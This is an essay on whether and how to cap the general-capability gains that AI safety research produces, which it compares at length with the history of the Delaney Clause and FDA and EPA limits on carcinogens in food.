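# Setting a limit on the capability gains that AI safety research may produce

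## Capability spillover from safety research

Capability spillover is a gain in general AI capabilities that results from work on AI safety. For example, a team trying to make an AI system more honest, or harder to misuse, may find something that also makes AI systems better at reasoning or writing code. Researchers also call this a "capabilities externality", after the economists' term for a side effect on people who had no part in the decision. Some people see the spillover as a drawback and others as a benefit, and those who see it as a drawback disagree about how much of it to accept.

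### Safety research and general capabilities

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or by pursuing unintended goals. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *When is AI safety research harmful*, illustrates the problem of unintended goals with a cleaning robot. Its designers have to give it a numerical score to maximise, and a score for clean floors doesn't account for the baby who crawls into the room, the Ming vase or the frayed electrical wires. The same sort of omission in a far more powerful system could do much greater harm.

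*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) sorts safety research into four areas. Robustness work helps a system withstand attacks and unusual situations. Monitoring work helps people notice misuse, hidden functions or goals that emerge unexpectedly. Alignment work tries to make the system less hazardous, for example by making it more honest or less inclined to seek power. Systemic safety work deals with the world around the system, including malicious uses of AI.

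The projects that funders pay for are more specific. In 2025, the large philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas in its *Request for Proposals*. These included attempts to provoke a model into behaviour its developers had tried to rule out, experiments on whether a model will fake good behaviour during training, and probes that read a model's internal activity for signs of harmful action. The British government's AI Security Institute also runs a fund for alignment research. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the fund covers how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

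General capabilities are broad abilities such as reasoning, knowledge, coding and planning. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe them as accuracy on typical tasks, decision-making in typical environments and reasoning on typical problems. They say "typical" because a theorem in machine learning shows that no method does best on every task that can be defined mathematically. Honesty and resistance to attack are different kinds of traits, since a model with broad knowledge can still give dishonest answers.

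The cleaning robot shows why one project can advance both safety and capability. Suppose its engineers protect the vase by giving the robot a better picture of the world, so that it can predict what will fall over when it bumps a table. The robot now breaks less, but it can also use that picture to plan almost anything else. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. Safety and capability may rise together, as they do in the robot, or somebody may repurpose a safety technique to make a system more suitable for release.

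Some safety research reduces a model's capabilities instead of increasing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that unlearning, which removes a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject such as virology, makes models safer but prevents some legitimate uses of that knowledge.

### Models A, B and C

Hendrycks and Mazeika define spillover by comparing three models. Model A is the baseline, and a researcher wants to raise its score on a safety metric, a measurable stand-in for a safety goal. One approach produces model B, which scores higher than A on the metric and has the same general capabilities. Another produces model C, which also scores higher than A on the metric but is more capable than A. The extra capability in C is the spillover.

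A researcher might score a chatbot on how seldom it states falsehoods. Training it to express uncertainty would improve the score without adding to its knowledge, resulting in a model B. Teaching it more facts would also improve the score, but the resulting model C would be more useful for nearly everything, including things its makers would rather it did not do. Nobody could tell B from C by the metric alone. The example follows Hendrycks and Mazeika's treatment of truthfulness, which they split into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches the odds of being right) and honesty. They argue that accuracy plainly advances general capabilities, so a researcher who wants a clear safety gain would do better to work on calibration and honesty.

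Hendrycks and Mazeika call C's effect on overall safety unclear rather than harmful. A more intelligent model can avoid failures that a less intelligent one would not, but it can also do more damage if it acts destructively or if someone directs it to malicious ends. They also borrow the distinction between intellectual and moral virtues to point out that a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent need not be honest or kind. The higher score on the safety metric is therefore a real gain, but the higher capability may add to that gain or reduce it, and the metric does not show which.

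Hendrycks and Mazeika have a second reason for preferring B. Capabilities are advancing anyway because most of the field works on them, and some safety metrics improve as a by-product. A safety researcher who produces model C may only have sped up an improvement that was already coming. They want safety research to improve safety more than it would have improved by default.

The milder advice is for researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, and the stricter advice, meant for the more cautious among them, is to avoid spillover altogether. A project with a large safety gain and a slight capability gain could satisfy the milder advice but fail the stricter one, and many real projects probably fit that description.

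### Differential progress

Differential progress is progress that improves safety more than it improves general capabilities. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) started from the premise that a ban on a technology will probably fail if the technology is feasible and has large commercial potential. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended "differential technological development", or slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant developing vaccines and antiviral drugs ahead of biological weapons. He considered a development that helped attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, with some exceptions for countries one trusts.

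In the same few paragraphs, Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early, which fits poorly with later uses of the idea. He reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually anyway, and that it could help with other risks, for instance by shortening the period in which people have dangerous nanotechnology and no defence against it. In 2002, then, he placed advanced AI mostly among the technologies to accelerate. Hendrycks and Mazeika, who cite Bostrom for the concept, instead apply the distinction within AI research, separating safety from general capabilities. Whether AI capabilities should come slowly requires a separate argument about speed, because the principle that defences should come first does not settle it.

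### Why the speed of capability progress matters

The usual argument is that faster progress leaves less time for safety work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a simple version. An AI developer has a capability frontier, the most advanced level it has reached, and a safety range, the highest level it could handle safely. The developer is safe if and only if the safety range lies above the frontier. If capabilities advance twice as fast, each generation of AI systems is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it for safety research. They therefore make less safety progress at each capability level, and have made less in total by the time any given level is reached.

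Better AI may speed up safety research as well, but perhaps by less than it speeds up capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

People inside AI companies are now also voicing concern about the speed of AI development. In late July 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed, according to *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published the following week by the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project.

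Slowing capability research does not always make AI safer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company whose safety research builds up knowledge that reduces every later danger. Slower capability research lets more of this knowledge accumulate before each new capability level arrives. But it also keeps the world at each level for longer, and in Gan's model part of the danger grows with time, because the longer an AI system is in use, the more chances there are for people to misuse it or for it to act against its developers' intentions.

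Others welcome faster progress for its benefits. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects artificial general intelligence to raise living standards, deepen human knowledge and lower barriers to innovation, and holds that these benefits outweigh the risks if developers take proper precautions. It notes that safety would be easy if it were the only goal, since nobody would have to build the technology. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, go further. According to Semafor, they dismissed the notion that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity when the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China temporarily pause frontier research. The think tank IFP proposes specifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and shifting resources away from them only if they cross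 a threshold.

A thoroughgoing accelerationist would see model C as two improvements from one effort. A limit on spillover makes sense only to someone who thinks faster AI progress does some harm, though they need not think the harm is large or that it outweighs everything else.

### Who has to decide, and what

Four kinds of decision-maker can respond to capability spillover. A researcher chooses the project, the method, what to measure and what to publish. A funder decides which proposals to pay for and on what conditions. An AI company divides its computing power among safety research, capability research and paying customers, and decides whether to use a safety team's discovery in its next model. A regulator can set rules for all companies, but knows less about any project than the people running it.

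The regulator's problem has become more pressing because several recent proposals would move a great deal of computing power into safety research. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies might eventually have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research whose code and results they must publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. In modelling the effects, it assumes, without measurements to support the figure, that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on them directly. If that is about right, the effective share of compute going to capabilities would be about 10%, double the official share.

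A zero rule, which would forbid any spillover once someone found it, is hardly practical. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and thinks a regulator would find it very difficult to tell them apart, partly because companies know more than regulators do and partly because the distinction is ambiguous. A zero rule could also block worthwhile projects. Suppose, in the terms of *Against racing to AGI*, that a project raises the safety range by three steps and the capability frontier by one. The project would widen the margin of safety by two steps, but a zero rule would stop it. (The numbers are invented, and nobody has a common scale on which to count such steps.) With no limit at all, a company could do ordinary capability research, call it safety, and use up the time that safety research was supposed to gain. The limit therefore has to allow some spillover,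 and the remaining question is how much is tolerable.

US food law is a useful precedent. The Delaney Clause of 1958 set a limit of zero for carcinogens, and regulators later replaced part of it with small limits above zero. The comparison is weak on measurement, because an idea spreads through papers, conversations and other people's code, which makes its influence much harder to measure than the dose of a carcinogen in food. The harms also differ, since Hendrycks and Mazeika grant that more capability sometimes makes a model safer, and nobody thinks that adding a carcinogen does the same for food.

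Funders have so far set qualitative limits. *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million programme that the US National Science Foundation ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, turned away projects whose safety gains would come "primarily as a downstream effect" of better scores on standard performance measures such as accuracy. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*, for a call on the safety of many AI agents acting together, rules out work aimed primarily at capabilities without a clear safety motivation. The foundation will not fund a project whose main contribution is a system that performs a task better and whose safety analysis is an afterthought, however the applicants frame it.

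Both rules depend on the word "primarily". They usefully screen out capability research presented as safety research. But a project with a sincere safety aim and a large spillover could pass either test, and neither funder says how much spillover is too much. The overview of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call and the British institute's statement of its research goals contain no spillover rule. As of December 2026, no funder or AI company is known to have set a numerical spillover limit.

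The AI Futures Project comes closest to proposing a numerical limit. It would first require companies to spend a small share of their compute, perhaps 5%, on transparent safety research, so that the result would be acceptable to regulators even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would then adjust the rules until the work seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the share to about 25%. The 5% limits the compute at stake while regulators learn, but the project does not define how much capability progress would be too much.

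## The Delaney Clause and what a zero rule did

The Delaney Clause, a provision of US food law, bars regulators from approving an additive once they find that it causes cancer in people or animals, however small the amount or the risk. Congress passed it in 1958 at the urging of Representative James Delaney of New York, and most of it is still in force. Its history shows what can happen to a limit of zero when the science changes.

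### Why Congress chose zero

*Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998), a lawyer's defence of the clause, begins with a House committee that Delaney chaired. The committee spent two years investigating chemicals in food and in 1952 asked Congress to control them. At a luncheon that year, the film star Gloria Swanson told several hundred congressional wives to go home and make their husbands vote for Delaney's proposal.

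The biggest impetus for the clause was the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision to allow small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide and known carcinogen, in food. In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit appeals court quoted Delaney's complaint that the decision had opened the door to carcinogens "even if only a little". He wanted that door "slammed shut and locked".

The FDA at first opposed Delaney. Its own bill already barred any additive its maker had not shown to be harmless, so a special rule for cancer looked redundant, and the House committee left it out. In the two weeks before the floor debate, the Eisenhower administration changed its mind. A senior official wrote that it would be "anomalous" to single out one class of diseases, but that the administration would not object if mentioning cancer calmed people's fears. This rigid rule therefore passed partly to reassure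 the public.

The clause said that "no additive shall be deemed to be safe" if officials found that it would "induce cancer" in people or animals that ate it, or if other appropriate tests pointed to the same result. An appropriate animal experiment was enough to trigger the ban. The FDA could judge whether the experiment was appropriate and whether it showed that the additive caused cancer, but it could not then consider how much of the substance people would eat, how large the risk was or what good the additive did. Congress extended the rule to colour additives in 1960 and kept a version of it in a 1968 law on animal drugs.

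The main argument for zero was that nobody knew a safe dose. For an ordinary poison, toxicologists look for a dose that has no effect and set the limit well below it. If a carcinogen can start a tumour by damaging a single cell, there may be no such dose. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, told Congress in 1960 that no one could say "with any assurance at all how to establish a safe dose". He added that people were already exposed to carcinogens they could not avoid, which made it more important not to add others deliberately. The D.C. Circuit quotes his testimony at length in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the leading case on the colour rule.

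Congress also wanted to limit what officials could decide. Some scientific witnesses wanted officials to be able to allow a minute amount of a carcinogen after a panel had weighed the facts. The House committee refused because this would weaken the clause. Flemming rejected the charge that the clause kept scientists from using their judgement. He said it left them all the judgement that existing knowledge could support, and that his department would ask Congress for the authority to set safe doses if science one day found a basis for them.

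### How the rule became stricter

Chemists in the 1950s could typically find a contaminant in food at around one part per million. By the 1980s they could find many substances at one part per billion, and some at one part per trillion. Better detection mattered because the law's definition of a food additive includes any substance that may reasonably be expected to end up in food through its intended use, such as a chemical that seeps out of a bottle. The D.C. Circuit observed that a minute amount of any bottle will migrate into the drink inside it. A laboratory in 1958 might have reported none of the chemical, and a laboratory in 1985 might have found it in the same drink at the same concentration. If the chemical caused cancer in rats, the 1985 finding made it an illegal additive under the same law.

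Cancer testing improved as well. According to an industry association in the D.C. Circuit case, scientists knew of only four human carcinogens in 1958, but by 1978 they knew of 37, and of more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals. The numbers grew partly because researchers give test animals very high doses. In a group of fifty rats, a risk of one in a thousand would usually produce no tumours, so researchers raise the dose to make any effect visible. This method is sensible for finding hazards, but it reveals little about the risk at the doses people eat. The association claimed that the list of animal carcinogens had come to include vitamins C and D, calcium and protein, and that a literal reading of the clause would deprive Americans of a healthy diet.

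The court thought this was exaggerated. Congress had known in 1960 that some common foods were suspected of causing cancer, and the law exempts ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, with special provision for those in use before 1958. But the association was right about the direction of change. In 1958 the rule applied to a handful of known carcinogens at levels laboratories could then measure. Thirty years later the same wording applied to hundreds of substances at levels perhaps a thousand or a million times lower, an expansion Congress had never voted for.

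### Animal drugs, saccharin and an impure dye

Congress made its first exception in 1962. Farmers were fattening cattle with diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that causes cancer, and the clause, read literally, blocked new approvals. The exception allowed a carcinogen in animal feed if it did not harm the animals and left no residue in the meat, milk or eggs. Congress defined "no residue" to mean that officials found none using a government-approved method.

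Under that definition, zero meant any amount too small for the approved method to detect. The FDA eventually had to decide how sensitive a method needed to be, because almost anything would pass a crude one and the best available one would get stricter every few years. This helped lead the agency to a numerical risk limit. In the early 1970s, more sensitive tests found traces of DES in the livers of treated cattle, and after a long legal fight the FDA banned the drug for livestock in 1979.

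The rule came under more political pressure in 1977, when the FDA proposed to ban saccharin after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats fed the equivalent of hundreds of cans of diet soda a day. The FDA had already banned the main alternative, cyclamate, in 1969, so saccharin was the only low-calorie sweetener left on the US market, and diabetics and dieters protested in great numbers. Later that year Congress suspended the ban for 18 months and required a warning label instead, and it kept renewing the suspension. Researchers later concluded that the tumours came from a process particular to rats, and Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000.

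A third way around the rule came from the FDA's reading of the word "additive". The dye Green No. 5 did not itself cause cancer in animals, but it contained traces of an impurity that did. The FDA approved the dye because it read the clause as applying to the additive as a whole and not to each of its constituents. This reading was consistent with the law's wording, and another appeals court agreed with it in 1984.

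### Two dyes with trivial risks

In August 1986 the FDA approved Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 for use in cosmetics, though it did not dispute that both dyes caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the risk to people who used the dyes in products such as lipstick, face powder and hair cosmetics. Using cautious assumptions, the panel put the lifetime risk of cancer at no more than 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17 and 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and announced that it would treat any lifetime risk below 1 in a million as *de minimis*, a term from the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

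The D.C. Circuit noted that a person runs a 1-in-a-million lifetime risk by spending about 17 hours a year in Denver, where cosmic radiation is stronger, instead of in Washington. The risk from Red No. 19 was a ninth of that. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced the worst-case lifetime risk, Red No. 19 would have caused about 27 cancers, and Orange No. 17 most likely none. A dye exactly at the FDA's limit would have caused about 240.

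Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued, and in 1987 the judges struck down the approvals "with some reluctance". They accepted the risk figures and agreed that the risks were trivial. They also thought the ban might make people less safe, because the zero rule covered only cancer. A cosmetics maker who could not use a carcinogenic dye with a risk of 1 in 20 million might switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way, with a risk of 1 in 10 million.

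Their first reason was the law's wording. For every other kind of harm, the law required the FDA to weigh several factors, including exposure and cumulative effect, but for cancer it said only that a colour was unsafe if the FDA found that it induced cancer. Courts normally presume that an agency may ignore trivial matters, but not where Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", as it had been here. The legislative record also supported this reading, because the House committee had heard and rejected a proposal very like the FDA's new policy.

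The FDA argued that a trivial risk is different from a safe dose, since the old debate had been about whether any dose carried no risk at all. The judges accepted the distinction but reasoned that if Congress would not let officials permit a dose they believed to be harmless, it could hardly have meant to let them permit one with a small but real risk. They also rejected a late attempt to redefine "induce cancer" so that a dye could cause tumours in rats without meeting the legal definition.

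One usual reason for ignoring trivial risks is that it saves officials' time. The judges pointed out that it saved none here, because the FDA had to do the animal tests first and then a full risk assessment. A zero rule lets the agency stop after the animal tests, which is a real advantage even to people who think the outcome in this case was silly.

The court suggested several reasons Congress might have wanted such a rule. The country was alarmed about cancer, legislators thought dyes had little value (Delaney himself said they had none apart from "eye appeal"), and Congress could always correct a mistake. The judges thought the time for a correction "may well have arrived", but that Congress would have to make it.

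### Four pesticides and the raw-food inconsistency

The 1987 ruling left open whether the food-additive clause was equally strict. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets the limits for pesticides in food, tested this in October 1988. It published a list of pesticides that caused cancer and announced that it would still allow them in processed food if the risk was negligible. A case over four of them reached the Ninth Circuit: benomyl, on raisins and tomato products; mancozeb, on raisins and in the bran and flour of several grains; phosmet, in cottonseed oil; and trifluralin, in peppermint and spearmint oils.

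The law treated raw and processed food differently. For a raw crop, the EPA could weigh a pesticide's benefits against its risks and set a residue limit above zero, even if the pesticide was a carcinogen. The same limit also covered food made from the crop. But if processing concentrated the residue above that limit, the residue counted as a food additive, and the Delaney Clause applied. For example, if the limit for a carcinogenic pesticide on fresh grapes were 5 parts per million, grape juice with 4 parts per million would be legal. Drying the grapes removes water and leaves the pesticide behind, so raisins might contain 15 parts per million, and the clause would forbid them however small the cancer risk.

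The ban therefore depended on whether a pesticide became concentrated during processing, which is not necessarily related to how dangerous it is. The National Academy of Sciences had made this criticism in a 1987 report, *The Delaney Paradox*. A weak carcinogen that became concentrated in raisins could be illegal, while a stronger one that did not become concentrated stayed on the market. Turner answers that there was never a paradox in law, because Congress had deliberately applied the same limits to raw and processed food and banned only the excess. That seems right as a reading of the statute, but it does not answer the scientific objection that the rule sorted pesticides by the wrong property.

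The EPA raised that objection in the Ninth Circuit and lost. The judges found the clause's language "clear and mandatory", and the history weakened the EPA's case because Aramite, the substance that prompted the clause, was a pesticide. The court quoted the food-law scholar Richard Merrill, who thought the clause explicit but imprudent, and replied that any change was up to Congress.

The direct effect on farming was probably modest. California growers used benomyl on about 40 processed crops and trifluralin on about 36, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, but a farm bureau spokesman said that none of the four pesticides was widely used in the state for processed food and that substitutes could probably be found. The growers were more worried about which pesticides would be next. EPA policy made the threat larger. The GAO, Congress's audit office, explained that the EPA canceled a pesticide's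 limit for a raw crop whenever the pesticide could not get one for the processed food. A ban that started with raisins could therefore reach fresh grapes, although the clause did not apply to them.

### What Congress changed in 1996

Congress responded with the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, which passed the House 417 to 0 and the Senate by unanimous consent. Turner shows that the act left the text of the Delaney Clause unchanged but removed all pesticide residues from the definition of a food additive. Several newspapers wrongly reported that it had repealed the clause.

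The Act set a new standard for pesticides, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which the accompanying committee report put at no more than one additional cancer per million lifetimes. The standard covered both raw and processed food. The Act also called for an extra tenfold safety margin for infants and children, and required the EPA to consider how different residues act together. The new standard replaced a ban with a small permitted risk for processed food, but was arguably stricter than before for raw food, since the old law had let the EPA balance cancer risk against a pesticide's usefulness. Both sides had a reason to support the Act, which helps to explain the 417 votes for it.

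Food and Water, a campaign group in Vermont, protested that 35 pesticides on the verge of a ban would stay in use, and remarked that "No Cancer" was a better rallying cry than "A Little Bit of Cancer". Turner raises the harder question of how many cancers a limit of 1 in a million allows when it applies to each of many pesticides separately. In 1996 it allowed around 250 cancers in the US population for one pesticide that everybody eats, but nobody had settled what the total across all pesticides should be.

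The zero rule survived for ordinary food additives, colours and animal drugs. A second bill in the same Congress would have replaced it with a standard of negligible risk, but it never got a committee vote. Companies had no ruling like *Les v. Reilly* to fear over colours, and supporters of the clause had little to gain from a bargain.

### Red No. 3 and the 2026 draft

The FDA applied the surviving part of the clause again on January 15, 2025, when it revoked its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye, in food and oral medicines. Samuels, in *Red Dye No. 3 and the Delaney Clause*, describes the decision as a response to a 2022 petition by consumer groups, who cited two studies in which the dye caused cancer in male rats. The FDA said that the rats developed cancer through a process that does not occur in humans, but that the law still required the ban. It gave food makers until January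 2027 to change their recipes.

The FDA banned Red No. 3 in cosmetics and external medicines in 1990 because of evidence of cancer in male rats. Although the Delaney Clause was supposed to be automatic, the FDA allowed the dye in sweets and cake frosting for another 35 years. The clause required the FDA to act on a finding of cancer but set no deadline. It took a petition, and perhaps California's own ban in 2023, to make the agency act. Critics of the clause can cite Red No. 3 as a ban on a harmless dye, while defenders can cite it as proof that the FDA will avoid even a mandatory rule unless someone makes it comply.

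The closest thing to an attempt to amend the clause in 2026 appears to be a discussion draft from April, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (2026). It would remove "common food ingredients" from the definition of a food additive. These are foods that people ordinarily ate or could buy by January 1, 1958, and substances derived from them. Changing the definition would also exempt them from the food-additive clause, as Congress did for pesticides in 1996. Most of the controversy concerns other provisions. CHLPI (2026), a health-law centre at Harvard, focuses on one that would override state food-safety rules, which have lately been a main source of pressure on the FDA.

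### The case for the rule and the case against it

Defenders of the clause value its simplicity. Once an additive causes cancer in a proper test, it is banned, and a company cannot reopen the question by hiring experts to lower the risk estimate. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Opening the Door for Carcinogens*, on the EPA's 1988 policy, illustrates their fear of letting regulators weigh the risk instead. It describes the EPA as "highly politicized" and notes that the agency had already used its new discretion to keep two carcinogens, Alar and captan, on fruit and vegetables.

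The risk estimates are also less certain than they look. Scientists produce a figure such as 1 in 19 billion by extrapolating from tumours in heavily dosed animals to tiny human doses, which requires assumptions. The D.C. Circuit acknowledged that all parties accepted the gaps in the evidence, and that choosing among the assumptions is partly a matter of policy. A defender of the clause can reasonably say that officials who choose the assumptions also, in effect, choose the risk estimate. However, the panel had chosen cautious assumptions, and even if its estimate for Orange No. 17 had been 10,000 times too low, the risk would still have met the FDA's limit.

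Another advantage is that the maker bears the burden of proof, though the clause is only partly responsible for this. The rest of the 1958 law already treats an additive as unsafe until a regulation permits it, so a maker would have to prove its safety even without the clause. The clause adds that once an additive is found to cause cancer, no proof of safety can get it approved.

Critics also object that the rule ignores substitutes. Osteen argues in *Pesticide Regulation Issues* that a rule based only on risk prevents regulators from comparing a pesticide with whatever farmers would use instead. A ban can then raise the total risk to health or the environment and make food more expensive to produce. The 1987 dye example raises the same problem, as does saccharin, whose likely substitute was sugar. The rule can also favour older substances over newer ones that may be safer. An ingredient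 in use before 1958 may qualify as safe based on long experience and skip the tests required of a new one, which might reveal a cancer risk.

On balance, the critics have the better argument about individual substances. It is hard to see what anyone gained from keeping Orange No. 17 out of face powder. The defenders' best argument is about how institutions behave. The evidence for it is weaker but not negligible, since an agency that took 35 years to apply a mandatory rule to Red No. 3 might have been even slower with an optional one.

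### Lessons for other zero rules

A zero rule in practice sets the limit at the smallest amount that current tests can detect. The limit then falls as the tests improve, unless the rule names a method or a sensitivity, as the 1962 exception for animal drugs did. A zero rule for capability gains in AI research would tighten in the same way, because a sensitive enough benchmark might detect some gain in almost any safety project.

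When a rule takes away officials' discretion over one decision, they tend to use it in others. Officials who could not decide how much cancer risk was acceptable argued about what counted as an additive, a residue or an induced cancer, and they could always put off a decision. This is worse than letting them set a limit openly, because outsiders have more trouble seeing what they have decided and why. Someone drafting a zero rule should expect disputes over its definitions and delays in applying it, and should write the definitions and deadlines with particular care.

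How long a zero rule lasts seems to depend on how much people want the things it bans. Congress suspended the ban on saccharin within months, but it has left the rule for dyes alone since 1960, and few people would protest the loss of a lipstick shade. A zero rule is therefore better suited to things people can easily do without, and poorly suited to work whose benefits are the reason for having a rule.

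Flemming's promise to return to Congress when the science improved was a sensible safeguard, but it had no deadline. Congress acted 38 years after passing the clause, because a court ruling threatened farmers, and it dealt only with pesticides. If the clause had included an expiry date, its supporters would have had to defend it against new evidence every few years, and Congress might have dealt with the dyes as well.

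## How regulators set limits above zero

The Delaney Clause kept the FDA from permitting any amount of a known carcinogen in food. It gave the FDA more discretion over chemicals that barely reach food and chemicals that nobody has tested for cancer. The FDA used that discretion to set its best-documented limit above zero, half a part per billion for packaging chemicals. Agencies under other laws could set small limits more openly, though one of them failed badly.

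### Trivial migration from a plastic bottle

In the mid-1970s, Monsanto and several other companies were developing unbreakable drinks bottles from a plastic called acrylonitrile copolymer. Some of the raw ingredient, acrylonitrile, stays loose in the plastic and can seep into the drink. The FDA at first allowed up to 300 parts per billion of acrylonitrile in food. In 1977, after tests showed harm to laboratory animals, the agency decided to withdraw its approval for the bottles.

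The companies responded with a bottle with far less loose acrylonitrile. A test that could detect 10 parts per billion found none in the liquid, but the FDA commissioner banned this bottle too. He had data from leakier bottles and assumed that migration falls roughly in proportion to the amount of loose chemical, so he concluded that some must still be reaching the liquid. He also wrote that the migration of "any amount" made a substance a food additive.

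As the D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto Company v. Donald Kennedy* (1979) points out, the commissioner's reading would make every saucepan and paper plate a food additive, because the second law of thermodynamics predicts some migration between any two substances in contact. The judges held that the FDA must find, with "a fair degree of confidence", that a substance gets into food "in more than insignificant amounts". It could still regulate an amount too small to detect, if it had reliable data to extrapolate from. The commissioner could also ignore an amount so negligible that it raised no safety concern, even allowing a wide margin for error.

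During the case, chemists lowered the test's detection limit from 10 parts per billion to 0.1, and the companies conceded that the new bottle did leak acrylonitrile. Their expert now argued that the leaking would stop if the plastic held less than 0.1 parts per million of loose acrylonitrile, about a thirtieth of what the new bottle held. The judges sent the case back to the FDA to consider this argument.

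After the ruling, the FDA could exempt a substance if the amount was too small to matter, even if a laboratory could detect it, so a limit no longer had to tighten with every new instrument. The FDA did not have to use this power, however. A commissioner has to give reasons for exempting a substance, but applying the law literally only requires showing that the substance fits the definition.

### From 477 carcinogens to half a part per billion

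The FDA could now ignore trivial migration but had no number for what counted as trivial. For three decades its staff had often told companies by letter that a material needed no approval because nobody could detect any migration. By the 1990s more sensitive tests had undermined many of those letters. The plastics industry had asked the FDA to exempt anything undetectable by a method sensitive to 50 parts per billion. The FDA looked instead for an amount at which even an untested chemical would probably be harmless, and its *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1993) explains how the agency found one.

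It started with a database of more than 3,500 long-term animal studies on 975 chemicals. It kept the 477 chemicals that had caused tumours when animals ate them, counting only results with less than a 1% probability of arising by chance. For each chemical it took the TD50, a measure of potency that is lower for more potent carcinogens. The TD50 is the daily dose that gives cancer to half the animals, after correcting for those that would have developed tumours anyway.

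The FDA then had to get from the dose that gives cancer to half the animals (the TD50) to one that gives cancer to almost nobody. It assumed that risk is proportional to dose, so reducing the risk from 1 in 2 to 1 in a million means dividing the dose by 500,000. For a chemical with a TD50 of 6.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, this gives 12.5 billionths of a gram per kilogram, or 0.75 micrograms (millionths of a gram) a day for a 60-kilogram person. In 1.5 kilograms of food, that is 0.5 parts per billion.

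When the FDA converts 0.5 parts per billion into a daily amount, it also counts 1.5 kilograms of drink. This doubles the intake to 1.5 micrograms and, by the same arithmetic, doubles the risk from that chemical to about 2 in a million. A factor of two is small compared with the uncertainty in going from rats to people, but it shows that such figures are rough.

Carcinogens differ enormously in potency, so the FDA plotted the potencies of all 477 on a logarithmic scale, where they formed a bell-shaped curve. Rulis, an FDA scientist, had already found the same shape with 343 carcinogens in *De Minimis and the Threshold of Regulation* (1987). Most of the 477 would each pose a lifetime cancer risk below 1 in a million at 0.5 parts per billion of the diet, and the FDA proposed that concentration as its threshold.

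One company or trade group objected that the FDA should have used the average TD50, which would have allowed a much higher threshold. The FDA replied, correctly, that a few very weak carcinogens would dominate the average. For example, if three chemicals have TD50s of 1, 10 and 1,000, the average is 337, which makes the two potent ones look far weaker than they are.

The threshold protects against most carcinogens but not all. The FDA relied on it being unlikely that an untested chemical both causes cancer and is unusually potent. Suppose, for illustration, that one untested chemical in ten is a carcinogen and that a third of carcinogens are potent enough to exceed the target risk. About 1 exempt chemical in 30 would then exceed it. The FDA also had to assume that the 477 were typical of all carcinogens, including undiscovered ones. Nobody can check that, but scientists tend to test chemicals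 they already suspect, so the 477 may well be more potent than the rest.

Two other facts supported the threshold of 0.5 parts per billion. In two-year feeding studies of 220 chemicals, only five, all of them pesticides, caused other kinds of harm below 1,000 parts per billion, and none did below 100. The threshold was also high enough to measure. The FDA assumes that a packaging material touches at least 5% of a person's diet, so 0.5 parts per billion of the whole diet means 10 parts per billion in the food it touches. Laboratories could reliably measure down to 1 or 2 parts per billion. A lower threshold would have forced the FDA to decide many cases based on what a test might have missed.

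Others looked at similar evidence and proposed different limits, so the evidence narrowed the choice but did not settle it. According to Food Safety Magazine's *How FDA's Threshold of Regulation Program Works*, scientists outside the FDA suggested a practical threshold between 1 part per trillion and 5 parts per billion in 1987, and a Canadian toxicology centre proposed 1 part per billion in 1990.

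### What the 1995 rule allows

The FDA's final rule, *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995), kept the threshold at 0.5 parts per billion in the diet. Eight comments called it too strict, but the FDA said none supplied data to justify a significantly higher figure.

The rule excludes any chemical that a study has shown to cause cancer, or whose structure gives reason to suspect that it does, even though the FDA worked out the limit from data on carcinogens. *Public Citizen v. Young*, the 1987 ruling on the two dyes, required the FDA to exclude the known carcinogens. As a result, 0.5 parts per billion of an untested chemical can be legal while the same amount of a weak but proven carcinogen is not. A company with an exempt chemical therefore has little reason to pay for a cancer study, because the result could only end the exemption.

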